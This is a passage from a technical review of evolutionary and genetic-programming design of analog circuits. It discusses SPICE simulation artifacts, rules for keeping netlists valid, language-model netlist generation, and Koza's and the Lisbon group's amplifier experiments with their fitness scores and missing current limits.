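| Two-input multiplexer | 8 | 100 | 95 | 19 |
| One-bit full adder | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
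| One-bit full adder | 25 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| One-bit full adder | 23 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| One-bit full adder | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Of 323 circuits with a perfect score, 217 (about two-thirds) failed in SPICE. Most failures involved few input combinations. In 55 of the 100 NAND/NOR runs, SPICE's output differed from the fast simulator's on only one of the eight combinations. The failure rate rose when the transistor limit was tighter, probably because a circuit with few transistors has to pass signals along paths that weaken them, and six levels are too coarse to show how much.

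The fast simulator was still useful. One evolved NAND/NOR gate with ten transistors works for every input in SPICE, while the equivalent built from standard gates needs 14. The failures did no harm because Žaloudek and Sekanina checked every winning circuit with a better model before relying on it. SPICE is far more accurate than a six-level simulator, so the failure rate of two in three can't be used to estimate how many SPICE-evolved analog circuits would fail in hardware. But a search using SPICE can also find circuits that the simulator gets wrong, as the search here kept doing despite restrictions meant to keep it among sensible designs.

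In *SpiceMixer*, Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) evolved static latches, which store one bit for as long as they have power. A dynamic latch stores its bit as charge on a small capacitance and loses it unless refreshed. The researchers scored circuits with a 16-nanosecond simulation, allowing 1 nanosecond for each state, and recognized that a dynamic latch might pass it too. So they simulated the best circuit from each of four runs again for 1.6 milliseconds, 100,000 times as long.

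Three of the four latches had perfect scores in the short simulation. In the long one, two kept them and the third fell just short. The fourth had been within 0.0001 of a perfect score, but its long simulation did not produce complete data, so whether SPICE could simulate that circuit depended on the time settings. A random search that the designers ran for comparison produced latches that scored only 0.0004 to 0.0027 below perfect in the short simulation, but those gaps grew by factors of 20 to 58 in the long one. SPICE may have computed every short waveform correctly, in which case the problem was the choice of test.

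### Ways to keep netlists valid

Later designers tried to avoid unsolvable netlists altogether. In *A novel tree-based representation for evolving analog circuits*, Shi, Minku and Yao (2022) divide earlier approaches into discarding, penalizing and repairing infeasible circuits. Discarding circuits can leave the first generation with little variety. Repairs include deleting dangling terminals, joining them to existing nodes, and attaching a large resistor, much as Koza's group did.

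Shi and colleagues repair invalid circuits. In their program trees, each end point is the number of a circuit node. If a number appears only once, one terminal is dangling, and the system changes the number to match another. It also makes sure that every external node of the embryonic circuit appears somewhere in the tree. These checks take little computation but are incomplete. A node that connects only two capacitors, or only two MOSFET gates, appears twice and passes, but it has no path for direct current.

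Another approach is to generate only circuits that SPICE is likely to solve. *A Robust Evolvable System for the Synthesis of Analog Circuits* (Torres Soto, Ponce de León Sentí and colleagues, 2010) describes each circuit as a list of parts. Each new part runs from the current node to ground, the output, an existing node or a new one, and crossover and mutation keep the circuit connected. The parts have values from manufacturers' standard series.

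Fewer than 1% of the resulting circuits failed in SPICE. A published average of 5.97 is labeled as a percentage, which seems to contradict this. It is probably the number of failures per run, since each run tested 600 circuits and 5.97 out of 600 is just under 1%.

That is a large improvement on a first generation in which most circuits fail, but these circuits were easier to simulate. They were passive filters with at most 20 parts and no transistors, whose nonlinear curves can keep Newton's method from converging. Although SPICE could solve almost all of the filters, they performed poorly. The best average fitness was 0.0032 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which corresponds to a total weighted error of about 309 volts. Torres Soto and colleagues attribute this to the very short runs and say they aimed to reduce failures.

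*SPECS* (Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026) applies its rules while changing a circuit. It starts from single-component circuits and adds, removes or rewires parts one at a time. Whenever possible, it chooses connections that leave at least two component terminals on every internal node, and it cleans up any exceptions afterwards. Gençer and colleagues say this keeps every offspring electrically valid. For bipolar transistors and resistors, the rule does prevent most floating nodes, but as described it allows an isolated ring of three resistors, because every node in the ring has two terminals.

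Gençer and colleagues report a success rate rather than a failure rate. A run succeeds if the output is within 5% of the largest target voltage at all 21 test inputs. Over 50 runs for each function, the system succeeded in 100% of runs for squaring and the cube root, 92% for cubing and 90% for the square root. The best earlier method had a 22% success rate on the cube root. They suggest that valid netlists, starting with small circuits, and protecting unusual designs from early competition all contributed to the gain, so the rules alone may account for only part of it.

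SPICEMixer, the system that evolved the latches, works on the text of the netlist. It sorts the lines and names the nodes in a standard way, so that lines with similar roles tend to be in similar positions and two netlists can be combined line by line. Its random starting circuits obey some wiring rules.

To test whether further checks help, the designers evolved a two-input NAND gate with no checks, with all checks, and with each of four checks alone, applying the checks either during or after circuit generation. They ran each setting three times, and 28 of the 33 runs produced a gate with correct voltages and acceptable power. All three runs without checks and all six with every check succeeded, and the five failures were all in runs with a single check. Three runs per setting are too few to rank the checks, but a search that scores every candidate in SPICE can evidently do without them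 on a small task, because selection soon eliminates netlists that don't simulate.

### Netlists from a language model

Language models also make mistakes when they write netlists. According to *NetlistBench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, earlier work had found errors in nodes, parameters and connections, and several systems relied on simulation or syntax checks to repair the output. *NetlistBench* links these errors to the difficulty of preserving a circuit's structure in text where the position of each word carries meaning.

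*Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to SPICEMixer as one of several sources of candidate netlists. The system gives the model three good netlists with their scores, and the model generates a new one, which SPICE then simulates like any other. The system first renames the nodes to prevent misreadings. Ground becomes "net_gnd" because a 0 in an ordinary netlist can mean either ground or the number zero.

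The task was to classify iris flowers from four measurements, which the circuit receives as voltages. The model supplied about one candidate in seven, and its candidates helped raise the median final score over nine runs from 0.747 to 0.810. When the model supplied all the candidates, the median was 0.619, compared with 0.689 for the mixture after the same number of candidates. Uhlich and colleagues also decided against using the model to judge a netlist's quality before simulation, because they expected its judgment of unfamiliar circuits to be unreliable.

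A failed simulation scores −1. A circuit that SPICE can solve loses only 0.05 for each violation of a structural rule, such as a floating node, and 0.0025 for each transistor. The penalty for one floating node equals that for 20 transistors, but adding the node still raises the total score if its simulated benefit exceeds 0.05. For comparison, the median gain from the language model was 0.063. The soft penalty helps the search reach good circuits by way of flawed ones, but the final circuit still needs a separate check for violations.

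The system also simulates every candidate under 17 combinations of temperature, supply voltage and transistor speed, and averages the results. The designers chose this partly to avoid circuits that succeed only through artifacts of idealized transistor models. It should work well against a circuit that depends on one exact voltage, because that voltage will shift in most of the combinations. It would not remove a flaw that all 17 simulations share, such as a missing effect in the transistor equations. The best circuit classified 93.3% of the test flowers correctly under nominal conditions and 85.9% on average over all 17 combinations.

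### Power and device limits in the recent scores

A valid netlist can still describe a circuit that would burn out. The three recent systems differ considerably in how much their scores guard against this.

| | SPICEMixer, logic cells | SPECS | SPICEMixer with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply in the test | Low-voltage chip process | +15 and −15 V | 1.62 to 1.98 V |
| Transistors | Models of a real 130 nm process | SPICE default bipolar | Models of a real 130 nm process |
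| Power in the score | Yes | No | No |
| Current or voltage limits per device | No | No | No |

The omission matters most in SPECS. Its resistors can be as small as 1 ohm. A 1-ohm resistor between the two supplies would draw 30 amperes and dissipate 900 watts without changing the score, which depends only on the output voltage. Gençer and colleagues use the same default transistors as Sapargaliyev and Kalganova, with no breakdown, current limit or stored charge, so here too the transient simulation is effectively a DC sweep. This does not prove that the winning circuits draw too much current.

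SPECS also allows resistors as large as 1 gigohm, at which GMIN alone can shift a node by 15 millivolts. The best cube-root circuit has an average error of 1.41 millivolts. The best cubing circuit has an average error of 0.02 millivolts, on outputs that reach only 15.6 millivolts. SPICE's default tolerance for a 15.6-millivolt output is 0.017 millivolts, nearly as large as the cubing circuit's average error. The true solver error is probably much smaller than the tolerance, but comparing circuits with errors this small requires a second simulation with tighter tolerances and a different GMIN.

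The flower classifier is less exposed to this problem, although its score contains no power term either. Its supplies never exceed 1.98 volts, so its transistors can't reach the tens of volts that would break them down. Even a wide transistor in this process carries only about 10 milliamperes when fully on. The penalty for each transistor also somewhat discourages waste, but a classifier could still draw far more current than an engineer would accept.

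### Searching for bugs in the simulators

A simulator can also be wrong because of a bug in its code. Software testers look for such bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. SpiceFuzz (2026), by Ren, Liu and colleagues, applies fuzzing to SPICE. Uhlich and colleagues cite it as a related use of netlists written by a language model, where the aim is to find faults in the simulator rather than to design a useful circuit.

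Fuzzing has uncovered bugs in digital simulators. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes descriptions of digital hardware and several simulators run each one. Differences between their results indicate possible bugs. The system found 15 previously unreported bugs and inconsistencies in Verilator, Icarus Verilog and the commercial simulator ModelSim. Like the evolutionary systems, it needs valid inputs, because a simulator rejects a malformed file before running the code that contains the deeper bugs. When a file is rejected, the system returns the error messages to the language model so that it can correct the file.

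Comparing simulators is harder for analog circuits than for digital ones, where the results should match exactly. Two correct versions of SPICE can give results that differ within their tolerances, so a tester has to allow a margin and may miss bugs whose effects fall within it. Simulators that descend from the same Berkeley code may also share a bug and give the same wrong answer.

Genetic programming resembles fuzzing in that it runs tens of millions of strange netlists through a simulator, but it keeps the circuits with the best scores and does not look for disagreements between simulators. Koza's group repeated some simulations in MicroSim, which allowed a comparison of two simulators, but only on finished designs. Comparing the thousand best circuits of a run would have taken about four minutes at 0.25 seconds per circuit. If many had scored well in one simulator and badly in the other,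 the group would have had good reason to suspect the simulator before trusting the winning circuit.

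## Six patented circuits and the introduction of current limits

Repeating a simulation in a second simulator does not reveal an absurd supply current, and Koza's group had no other check for one in its best-known circuit work. Between 2000 and 2002, the group used a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers to evolve circuits that perform the functions of six recently patented ones. In 2004 it described what those runs had omitted and began an amplifier project that included some of what was missing.

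### The six circuits and what their scores measured

Streeter, Keane and Koza (2003) found tasks by browsing patents issued since January 1, 2000. Their paper, *Use of Genetic Programming for Automatic Synthesis of Post-2000 Patented Analog Electrical Circuits*, describes five circuits, and another brought the group's total to six. The tasks therefore came from outside the group, and each had a human design for comparison, but the group still had to decide what to measure in simulation.

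| Circuit | Inventors and patent holder | Function | Main elements of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage balun | Lee, Information and Communications University | Splits a signal into two of equal size and opposite polarity | Size and phase of both outputs at many frequencies, and distortion |
| Variable capacitor | Aytur, Lucent | Provides a capacitance set by a digital number | Output over time for eight digital settings and two analog signals |
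| Voltage-to-current converter | Ikeuchi and Tokuda, Mitsumi | Delivers a current proportional to the difference between two voltages | Current over time in four tests, with a varying voltage at the output |
| High-current load | Daun-Lindberg and Miller, IBM | Draws a controlled current from a voltage source under test | Current over time for two control signals |
| Cubic function generator | Cipriani and Takeshian, Conexant | Produces the cube of its input | Output over time in four tests on a 2-volt supply |
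| Tunable filter | Irvine and Kolb, Infineon | Passes frequencies below a limit set by a control signal | Frequency response at several control settings |

Four of the six scores use transient simulations, so they cover changing signals, unlike the static sweeps of 1997. Some fixtures also include a condition from the real application. The cubic generator has to work with only 2 volts, and the converter has to hold its current steady while the voltage at its output varies, as it would when driving different circuits. The scores do not cover extreme temperatures, changes in supply voltage or differences between manufactured parts.

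No single current limit suits every task. The high-current load circuit is meant to draw a large current, so a limit suited to a small amplifier would rule out every correct design. Engineers share such a current among several transistors partly to spread the heat. SPICE simulates the transistors at a fixed temperature, so heat has no effect on them, and evolved designs gain less from sharing the current than real circuits do.

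### Enormous currents and "clean hands"

In the 2004 book chapter *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues report that none of their earlier runs removed circuits that drew enormous currents or circuits that had no connection to the input signal, the output or the power supplies. They write that some circuits in unrestricted runs drew "preposterously large amounts of current".

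The designers reported this fault themselves, but they were describing candidates in the populations, not necessarily the published winners. Calculating each winner's operating point would show whether it had the fault.

The wide range of component values made such currents easy to produce. A range of ten orders of magnitude can include a 0.01-ohm resistor, which would draw 3,000 amperes between supplies of +15 and −15 volts.

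Koza and colleagues had deliberately withheld circuit knowledge, an approach they call "clean hands," to show what genetic programming could do with as little human help as possible. If a designer supplies a proven input stage, a skeptic can credit the designer with the result. The group therefore treated all six tasks alike and usually started from a single modifiable wire. It did not allow subprograms even for the variable capacitor and the high-current load, whose patented designs repeat the same parts many times.

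All 11 full runs on the six circuits produced a satisfactory design. Koza and colleagues take this as a sign that the method was far from its limits. They concede that the clean-hands approach is "entirely irrelevant to a practicing engineer" who has a real circuit to design.

The argument for clean hands is sound for hints about the solution, such as a ready-made input stage, because withholding a hint makes the task harder and success more impressive. It works less well for requirements. Leaving out a current limit makes the task easier, since circuits that would burn out can still win. The 11 successes are good evidence that the search could satisfy the fitness measures it was given, but there might have been fewer with a limit on supply current.

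The approach also had exceptions. Koza and colleagues note in their June 2004 slides that the group's system already removed dangling parts and isolated pieces of circuit. A current limit would have been a similar routine measure.

### An amplifier modeled on the LM124

The new project was modeled on the LM124, a commercial operational amplifier with a gain of 100 decibels. Its circuit has 13 transistors, two resistors, one capacitor and four current sources, which deliver a fixed current regardless of the voltage across them. Trent McConaghy, who had worked at a company that made analog design software, suggested the problem. The target for the runs in the chapter was only 40 decibels, which is amplification by a factor of 100, a thousandth of the LM124's. The runs also used supplies of +15 and −15 volts, whereas the LM124 circuit in the chapter has a single 5-volt supply.

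Koza and colleagues now checked that every candidate was connected to all its inputs, its output and both supplies. They also checked the current drawn from each supply. A candidate that failed either check received a severe penalty, which in practice removed it from the population. They expected the checks to save computing time and leave more useful variety among the remaining circuits.

The check covers only the total supply current, so it misses some faults. A circuit can draw a reasonable total and still send most of it through one small transistor. Excessive reverse voltage across a junction doesn't show up in the total, because the simulated junction doesn't break down.

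Koza and colleagues also replaced the earlier range of component values, which spanned ten orders of magnitude, with the principle that practical resistors and capacitors lie within about three. They justify this by the cost of chips. A resistor on a chip is often a long, folded strip of resistive material, and a capacitor is two overlapping conductive areas, so large values take up space and make each chip more expensive.

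A narrower range of resistor values can also limit current, although Koza and colleagues don't give this as a reason for using one. If the smallest resistor is 100 ohms, a single resistor across a 30-volt supply draws at most 0.3 amperes, but a transistor connected between the supplies can still carry far more. In the earlier system, splitting a resistor in parallel produced two full-sized copies and halved the total resistance, so repeated splits could take the combination well below the permitted minimum. Koza and colleagues suggest choosing the two new values so that the total stays the same.

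They also let the search insert small groups of transistors that engineers often use. A current mirror copies the current in one branch of a circuit to another, and a level shifter changes a signal's steady voltage. The other groups were a loaded current mirror and two voltage references. They took these groups from a catalog that Graeb, Zizala and colleagues published in 2001 for a different purpose, choosing transistor sizes.

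Finally, every candidate began with the same input stage, a differential pair, in which the difference between two input voltages steers current from one side to the other. This project's version had four transistors, two inputs and three outputs. The search had to design a circuit to connect those three outputs to the amplifier's single output. The group could build the pair into the embryonic circuit or put the instructions for it at the top of every program tree. In the second case, the group could protect the instructions from crossover and mutation or leave them open to change.

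The differential pair already subtracts one input from the other, so the search does not have to rediscover how to do this. The pair's transistors are perfectly matched in simulation, so these runs left out the offset that a mismatch would add.

### Sixteen requirements and five test fixtures

The group's earlier amplifier scores had three or four elements, and this one had 16, measured in five test fixtures:

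| Fixture | Arrangement | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 Hz signal, 1-megohm feedback resistor, 100-farad capacitor | Gain, unity-gain bandwidth, phase margin |
| 2 | As above, with the two inputs switched | The same three quantities |
| 3 | No signal or capacitor; 1 megohm from the inverting input to ground | Bias current |
| 4 | No signal or capacitor; a wire for feedback | Offset |
| 5 | Signals at 3 and 5 Hz, different loads | Initial 10 dB of gain, output under load, output swing, offset and three comparisons with an ideal amplifier |

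The remaining elements were supply current and a check that switching the inputs inverted the output. Bias current is the small current that flows into an amplifier's inputs. The unity-gain bandwidth, here required to be 900 kHz, is the frequency at which the gain has dropped to 1. Phase margin is how much more delay the amplifier could add at that frequency before feedback made it oscillate. The 96-decibel amplifier's score had not included phase margin or supply current.

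The score covered much more of what a datasheet specifies than the earlier scores had, but it still omitted power supply rejection, slew rate and the limits of individual transistors.

The 100-farad capacitor is itself an idealized part. At constant voltage it acts as an open circuit, so the 1-megohm resistor feeds the output back to an input and holds the amplifier near its balance point. At 1 Hz the capacitor's reactance is 0.0016 ohms, so it acts as a short circuit and practically eliminates the feedback. SPICE can then measure the gain of the candidate circuit alone.

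Nobody could build a useful physical version of this fixture. The capacitor and resistor have a time constant of 100 million seconds, so the voltages would take more than three years to get most of the way to their final values. A real 100-farad capacitor would also typically leak more than the 15 microamperes that the resistor can carry at 15 volts. SPICE avoids the wait by computing the operating point directly.

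The ideal part does no harm here because it belongs to the test equipment. A builder doesn't need to include it in the amplifier, and the gain SPICE measures is a real property of the candidate. The part's size makes sense for the LM124 because, with an ordinary 1,000-microfarad capacitor, the leftover feedback at 1 Hz would change a gain of 100 by less than 2% but would ruin a measurement of a gain of 100,000. An engineer at a workbench would choose another method, such as a smaller capacitor and a higher test frequency.

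The fifth fixture includes a 1-farad capacitor as well as another of 100 farads. It also contains ideal blocks that subtract, multiply, integrate, divide and take square roots, so SPICE performs part of the scoring as it simulates the circuit. One result is the direction cosine, which compares the shape of the actual output y(t) with that of an ideal amplifier's output g(t):

cos θ = ∫ y·g dt / (√(∫ y² dt) · √(∫ g² dt))

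It equals 1 when the two have the same shape, whatever their sizes, and −1 when one is the inverse of the other. The gain ratio divides one square root by the other, so it compares only their sizes. With separate measures, the search can identify a circuit whose output waveform has the right shape but is too small. The blocks are no more a problem than the capacitors, as long as they draw no current from the candidate.

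### Why a plain wire can score well

Adding requirements can make a trivial circuit score well. A wire from input to output adds no distortion and no offset, so if gain, offset and distortion have equal weight, the wire is perfect on two of the three. Koza and colleagues point out that almost any single change to the wire makes its score worse, so the search can easily get stuck there.

Suppose that each of the three penalties runs from 0 to 1, and the target gain is 100. These made-up scores show the problem:

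| Candidate | Gain penalty | Offset penalty | Distortion penalty | Total | Total with 10 added below 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wire, gain 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| One badly used transistor, gain 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

On the plain total, selection favors the wire, although only the transistor circuit amplifies. To correct this, the group heavily rewarded the first 10 decibels of gain, which has the same effect as the extra penalty in the last column. A gain of 10 decibels is a factor of about 3.2, and even one poorly used transistor can provide it. Once most of the population amplifies, selection can use the other requirements to compare amplifiers.

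The fifth fixture also lowers the score that a plain wire can get. A wire from the non-inverting input reproduces the 3 Hz signal but not the 5 Hz one. If both signals have the same amplitude, the wire's direction cosine over a whole second is 1/√2, or about 0.71. It would have been 1 if the test had used only one signal.

The 96-decibel amplifier's score had the opposite weakness. Gain made up nearly all of it, so a wire could not score well, but the offset hardly mattered. For the new score, the group estimated a bad but likely value for each of the other 15 elements and set the penalty for each of those values at 30,000. Most elements also added no penalty once a candidate met the requirement, so improving an offset that was already good enough did not improve the score.

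This is a sensible way to avoid deciding how to weigh decibels against millivolts. It still depends on each worst-case estimate, and the estimate for supply current proved critical.

### The best 40-decibel amplifier and its 30 milliamperes

Candidates with at least 10 decibels of gain and other signs of amplifier-like behavior appeared by generation 1. In generation 17 the search found a core that lasted for the rest of the run, consisting of the differential pair, one more transistor and a resistor, linked to the positive supply and the output. Later, a current source met the load requirement, another brought the bias current below its limit in generation 104, and a current mirror fixed the offset in generation 113.

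The best circuit appeared in generation 120. It has 21 transistors, three diodes and five current sources, and its three numbered resistors have values of 521 ohms, 1.77 megohms and 3.27 megohms. Koza and colleagues report that it met every constraint and every minimum specification except the one for supply current, which was 30 milliamperes. By comparison, the four current sources in the LM124 schematic in their slides add up to 0.16 milliamperes.

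The published values suggest where the 30 milliamperes goes. If the 521-ohm resistor runs from the +15-volt supply to an output near 0 volts, it carries

15 V / 521 Ω = 28.8 mA

which is almost the whole supply current. The five current sources total only 2.4 milliamperes, so they can't account for it. This explanation is an inference from the component values and the description of the core, and an operating-point calculation could confirm it.

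If it is right, the circuit has an ordinary design weakness rather than a simulator artifact. A small resistor lets the output deliver current to a heavy load. For example, a 521-ohm resistor could pull the output up to 9.9 volts across a 1,000-ohm load. A resistor ten times larger would cut the idle current to about 2.9 milliamperes, but the output could reach only 2.4 volts across the same load. Engineers usually avoid this tradeoff by using two output transistors, one to supply current to the load and one to draw it back.

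The current could still overheat a transistor in hardware. If it all continued through one transistor to the −15-volt supply, that transistor would dissipate about 0.43 watts, enough to make a 2N3904 in its plastic case roughly 86 °C hotter than its surroundings. It would survive at room temperature but not at 105 °C, which Koza and colleagues give as an example of a temperature at which a real circuit might have to work. At 105 °C, its internal temperature would reach about 190 °C, well above the limit of 150 °C.

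The way the group set the penalty probably explains why a circuit with a current of 30 milliamperes survived selection. As an illustration, suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the current and reaches 30,000 at the assumed worst case. The penalty for 30 milliamperes would be only 90 if the worst case were 10 amperes, but 9,000 if it were 100 milliamperes. In another run, Koza and colleagues used what they call an arguably more realistic worst case for supply current, and the best circuit of that run met the supply-current requirement.

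That circuit missed a different requirement. Its bias current was 112 nanoamperes, above the limit of 80. The excess is minor for many uses but serious for a few, depending on the resistance of the signal source. With a 1-megohm source, the extra 32 nanoamperes would shift the input by 32 millivolts, which an amplifier with a gain of 100 would turn into 3.2 volts. With a 1,000-ohm source, the shift would be only 32 microvolts.

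Neither published circuit met all 16 requirements, but the group disclosed both failures. When a requirement is part of the score, an engineer has a number to compare with a datasheet, even if the circuit misses the requirement.

### Ideal parts left in the winning circuit

The diagram of the generation-120 amplifier also has five 1-gigohm resistors without part numbers. They are probably the repair resistors that Koza's system attached to nodes with no path to ground, since those have the same value. If so, at least some of the transistors have a terminal that would float if the circuit were built without them. Several of these transistors may contribute nothing, and a builder could delete them. Others might depend on the roughly 15 nanoamperes that such a resistor can carry at 15 volts, which isn't negligible in a circuit with a bias-current limit of 80 nanoamperes. Simulating the circuit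 without the five resistors, or with their ground ends moved to the positive supply, would show whether they matter.

The narrower range evidently still allowed some extreme values. The three numbered resistors span a factor of about 6,300, or nearly four orders of magnitude. The megohm resistors would also take up a lot of space on a chip. With a resistive film of 200 ohms per square, the 521-ohm resistor needs a strip less than three times as long as it is wide, while the 3.27-megohm resistor needs one more than 16,000 times as long as it is wide.

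The rule also applied only to resistors and capacitors. The amplifier's current sources range from 13.7 picoamperes to 1.37 milliamperes, a factor of 100 million. The smallest delivers slightly less than the 15 picoamperes that SPICE's GMIN conductance carries across a junction at 15 volts. It probably has no function unless it feeds one of the 1-gigohm resistors, where it would produce 13.7 millivolts.

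An ideal current source can also create an artifact because it maintains its current at any voltage, even one far beyond the supplies. The 1.37-milliampere source would produce more than 2,400 volts across a 1.77-megohm resistor if nothing else in the circuit limited the voltage. If neither end of such a source connects to a power supply, it can also add energy to the circuit without adding to the measured supply current. There is no evidence that the evolved amplifier used either effect. Engineers also often draw current sources as single symbols, as in the LM124 schematic, but in the finished chip each one is a small transistor circuit that takes its current from the supply and needs some voltage to work. Building the evolved amplifier would require replacing all five sources with such circuits and simulating it again.

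### Only the load reached its corners

A corner is an extreme combination of conditions under which a circuit must still work. Koza and colleagues describe temperatures from −40 to +105 °C, a supply at 90% or 110% of its nominal voltage, and components at 75% or 125% of their nominal values. They simulated none of these, and the only corners in their runs were two extremes of the load at the amplifier's output.

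The search added a current source to meet the load corners, which is modest evidence that including corners in the score can change a circuit's topology as well as its component values. Including the other corners would have required too many simulations, because testing two extremes of each condition doubles the number with every condition added. The slides also list layout parasitics, the unintended resistance and capacitance of a physical chip, among the effects the group had not considered.

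The missing temperature and supply tests matter particularly for this amplifier, because its bias current and offset only had to meet their limits at 27 °C with perfectly steady supplies. Most requirements also stopped affecting a candidate's fitness once it met them, so a bias current of 40 nanoamperes gave little advantage over one of 79. Transistors typically need more base current when cold because their current gain falls, so a circuit just inside the limit at room temperature could easily exceed it at −40 °C.

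## CMOS amplifiers evolved with bias and foundry-model checks

The evolved amplifiers described so far used bipolar transistors, but most amplifiers on chips today use CMOS, which combines two complementary kinds of MOSFET, n-channel and p-channel. Each transistor in a CMOS amplifier needs a suitable steady current, called its bias current. To meet this requirement, Sripramong and Toumazou (2002), in *The invention of CMOS amplifiers using genetic programming and current-flow analysis*, screened circuits before simulating them, while a group at NOVA University Lisbon put current limits in the score. The Lisbon group later checked its best amplifier with transistor models for a 130-nanometer chip process.

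### How bias and size set a MOSFET's gain

The gate voltage of a MOSFET controls the current through a channel between two other terminals, the source and the drain. *CMOS Analog Design Using All-Region MOSFET Modeling* (2010) treats this current as a forward current minus a reverse current, both proportional to the channel's width divided by its length (W/L). At a high enough drain voltage, the reverse current becomes negligible and the transistor is in saturation. The drain voltage then hardly affects the current, as an amplifier requires. At a low drain voltage, the two currents partly cancel and the transistor is in the triode region, where it behaves more like a resistor.

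In the simplest SPICE model, called Level 1, the saturation current is approximately

I = (K/2) · (W/L) · V²

where K is a constant of the manufacturing process and V is the overdrive, the amount by which the gate-source voltage exceeds the threshold at which the transistor turns on. The transistor stays in saturation as long as its drain-source voltage is at least V. Its highest possible gain is 2/(λV), where λ measures how much the drain voltage still affects the current.

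*Automated Flat Circuit-Level Topology Generation*, a doctoral thesis from the Lisbon group (Gomes, 2024), uses K = 20.7 µA/V² and λ = 0.04 V⁻¹ for n-channel transistors. With these values, a transistor with a W/L of 20 and a bias current of 100 µA has an overdrive of 0.70 V and a maximum gain of 72. If its drain-source voltage drops to 0.1 V at the same gate voltage, the gain falls to 0.17. Quadrupling the bias current in saturation doubles the overdrive and halves the gain to 36, and making the channel four times as wide restores the gain to 72. A longer channel raises the gain by lowering λ but slows the transistor.

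A search could exploit a weakness in the Level 1 formula. Transconductance is the change in drain current per volt of change at the gate. In this model, transconductance per ampere of bias current equals 2/V, where V is the overdrive (the gate-source voltage minus the threshold voltage), so it grows without limit as the overdrive approaches zero. In a real MOSFET at room temperature, this ratio peaks at roughly 28 per volt, which the formula exceeds at overdrives below about 0.07 volts. A very wide transistor with a tiny bias current can therefore have a higher gain in simulation than any real transistor would.

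### Screening circuits by where current can flow

Sripramong and Toumazou's genetic programming system built amplifiers from single components and basic building blocks. Their current-flow analysis screened and corrected the circuits with design rules that did not depend on the topology. Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes (2024) report in *Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms* that the analysis found and corrected faulty designs before simulation.

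MOSFETs suit this approach because their gates draw practically no steady current. All the bias current has to flow through channels, resistors and current sources from the positive supply to ground or the negative supply, and a program can trace those paths without solving any equations. For example, a transistor whose drain connects only to the gates of other transistors has no path for a steady current, so its transconductance is zero and it can't amplify. Connecting a resistor from the drain to the positive supply would provide a path. This example illustrates the principle and is not one of Sripramong and Toumazou's published rules.

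Correcting a circuit lets it stay in the population and pass on its useful parts, which Koza's uniform penalty for unsolvable netlists did not do. Screening circuits before simulation saves the time SPICE would spend on hopeless candidates, whereas Koza's 2004 check on supply current needed a simulation first.

A transistor with a path for current may still lack a useful bias, because it may be in the triode region or carry a hundred times too much current. Detecting either problem requires an operating-point calculation or at least an estimate of the voltages.

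Sripramong and Toumazou report "a promising improvement" in the design of operational amplifiers. The current-flow rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the search could also use building blocks from a library.

### A genetic algorithm with changing goals

Campilho-Gomes and his colleagues gave their search no building blocks. Their genetic algorithm represented each circuit as a list of components with their types, values and connections. Crossover and mutation could change the length of the list. The team simulated every candidate in ngspice.

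The fitness here is a product of several factors, and higher is better. Most of the factors have the form

f = 1 − exp(−(desired/achieved)/w)

where w is a weight. For one amplifier, the desired supply current was 4 milliamperes and the weight was 0.25. A circuit that drew exactly 4 milliamperes had a factor of 0.98, while 30 milliamperes, the current of Koza's 40-decibel amplifier, would have given 0.41. The same factor applied to each of the two supplies, so together they would have cut the fitness to about 17% of its value. Because the factors multiply, excellent gain can't make up for an absurd current, as it can in a sum with badly chosen weights.

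Campilho-Gomes and colleagues credit three techniques for their results. One concerns harmful mutations. If a mutation lowers a circuit's fitness, the algorithm rejects it with probability

p = (e^(kx) − 1) / (e^k − 1)

where x is the smoothed fitness of the best circuits so far and k is a constant between 1 and 4. With k = 4, the search accepts about 88% of harmful mutations when x is 0.5 but only 18% when x is 0.95. It explores widely while the circuits are poor and makes smaller improvements once they are good.

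Another technique varies the penalty for the number of components. In a run for a bipolar amplifier with a gain of 10, the best circuit grew to 47 components before the search cut it back to 13. With Gomes's weights for this run, the penalty for 47 components rises from 1.4% to 12% of the fitness as the circuits improve. A heavy penalty from the start would have prevented the growth that apparently helped the search find a working circuit.

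The remaining technique divides a run into phases that first search for a working topology, then remove components, and finally shrink the transistors. In a run for a MOSFET amplifier with a gain of 80, the best circuit had 29 components after the first phase, 14 after the second and 7 at the end.

### Gates that float only some of the time

A MOSFET gate can lack a defined voltage even when SPICE accepts the netlist. In an evolved NAND gate that Gomes describes, several transistor gates shared a node that lost its connection whenever certain other transistors switched off. SPICE still computed a voltage for the node, which happened to give the correct output. In hardware, noise and leakage would have determined the voltage.

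To expose such nodes, Gomes connected every transistor gate through a large resistor to a source that alternated between logic 0 and 1 within each input state. A floating gate follows this source, which barely affects a properly driven gate. In this test, the NAND gate's output fell from 5 to 2.5 volts for half of one input state. The designers found this simulator artifact themselves. For amplifiers, they used sine waves instead of pulses. The extra resistors are needed only for the test, so a builder can leave them out. Gomes acknowledges that the method does not detect every floating gate.

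### From a simple model to a 130 nm process

Most of the searches used the Level 1 model because it takes much less computing time than detailed models. Level 1 is inaccurate for short channels, so these searches used channels 10 micrometers long. The final amplifier has 0.5-micrometer channels, so it required more accurate models.

| Target gain | Transistor model | Supplies | Current from each supply | Output with no input |
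|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Level 1 | ±2.5 V | 1.83 and 1.73 mA | −0.16 V |
| 40 | Level 1 | ±5 V | 0.81 mA | −3.34 V |
| 80 | Level 1 | ±5 V | 1.65 mA | −0.95 V |
| 100 | 130 nm process | ±0.8 V | 0.24 mA | 0.50 V |

The −3.34 volts in the second row is an offset that the designers did not penalize in that run, not a simulator error. They reported the result. For the next amplifier they added a penalty, but kept it small because stronger ones had disrupted the search in preliminary runs.

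For the target gain of 100 (40 decibels), the search had these ranges and goals at first:

| Quantity | Range or goal |
|---|---|
| Resistors | 10 Ω to 10 MΩ |
| Capacitors | 0.1 pF to 100 nF |
| W/L of each transistor | 1 to 500 |
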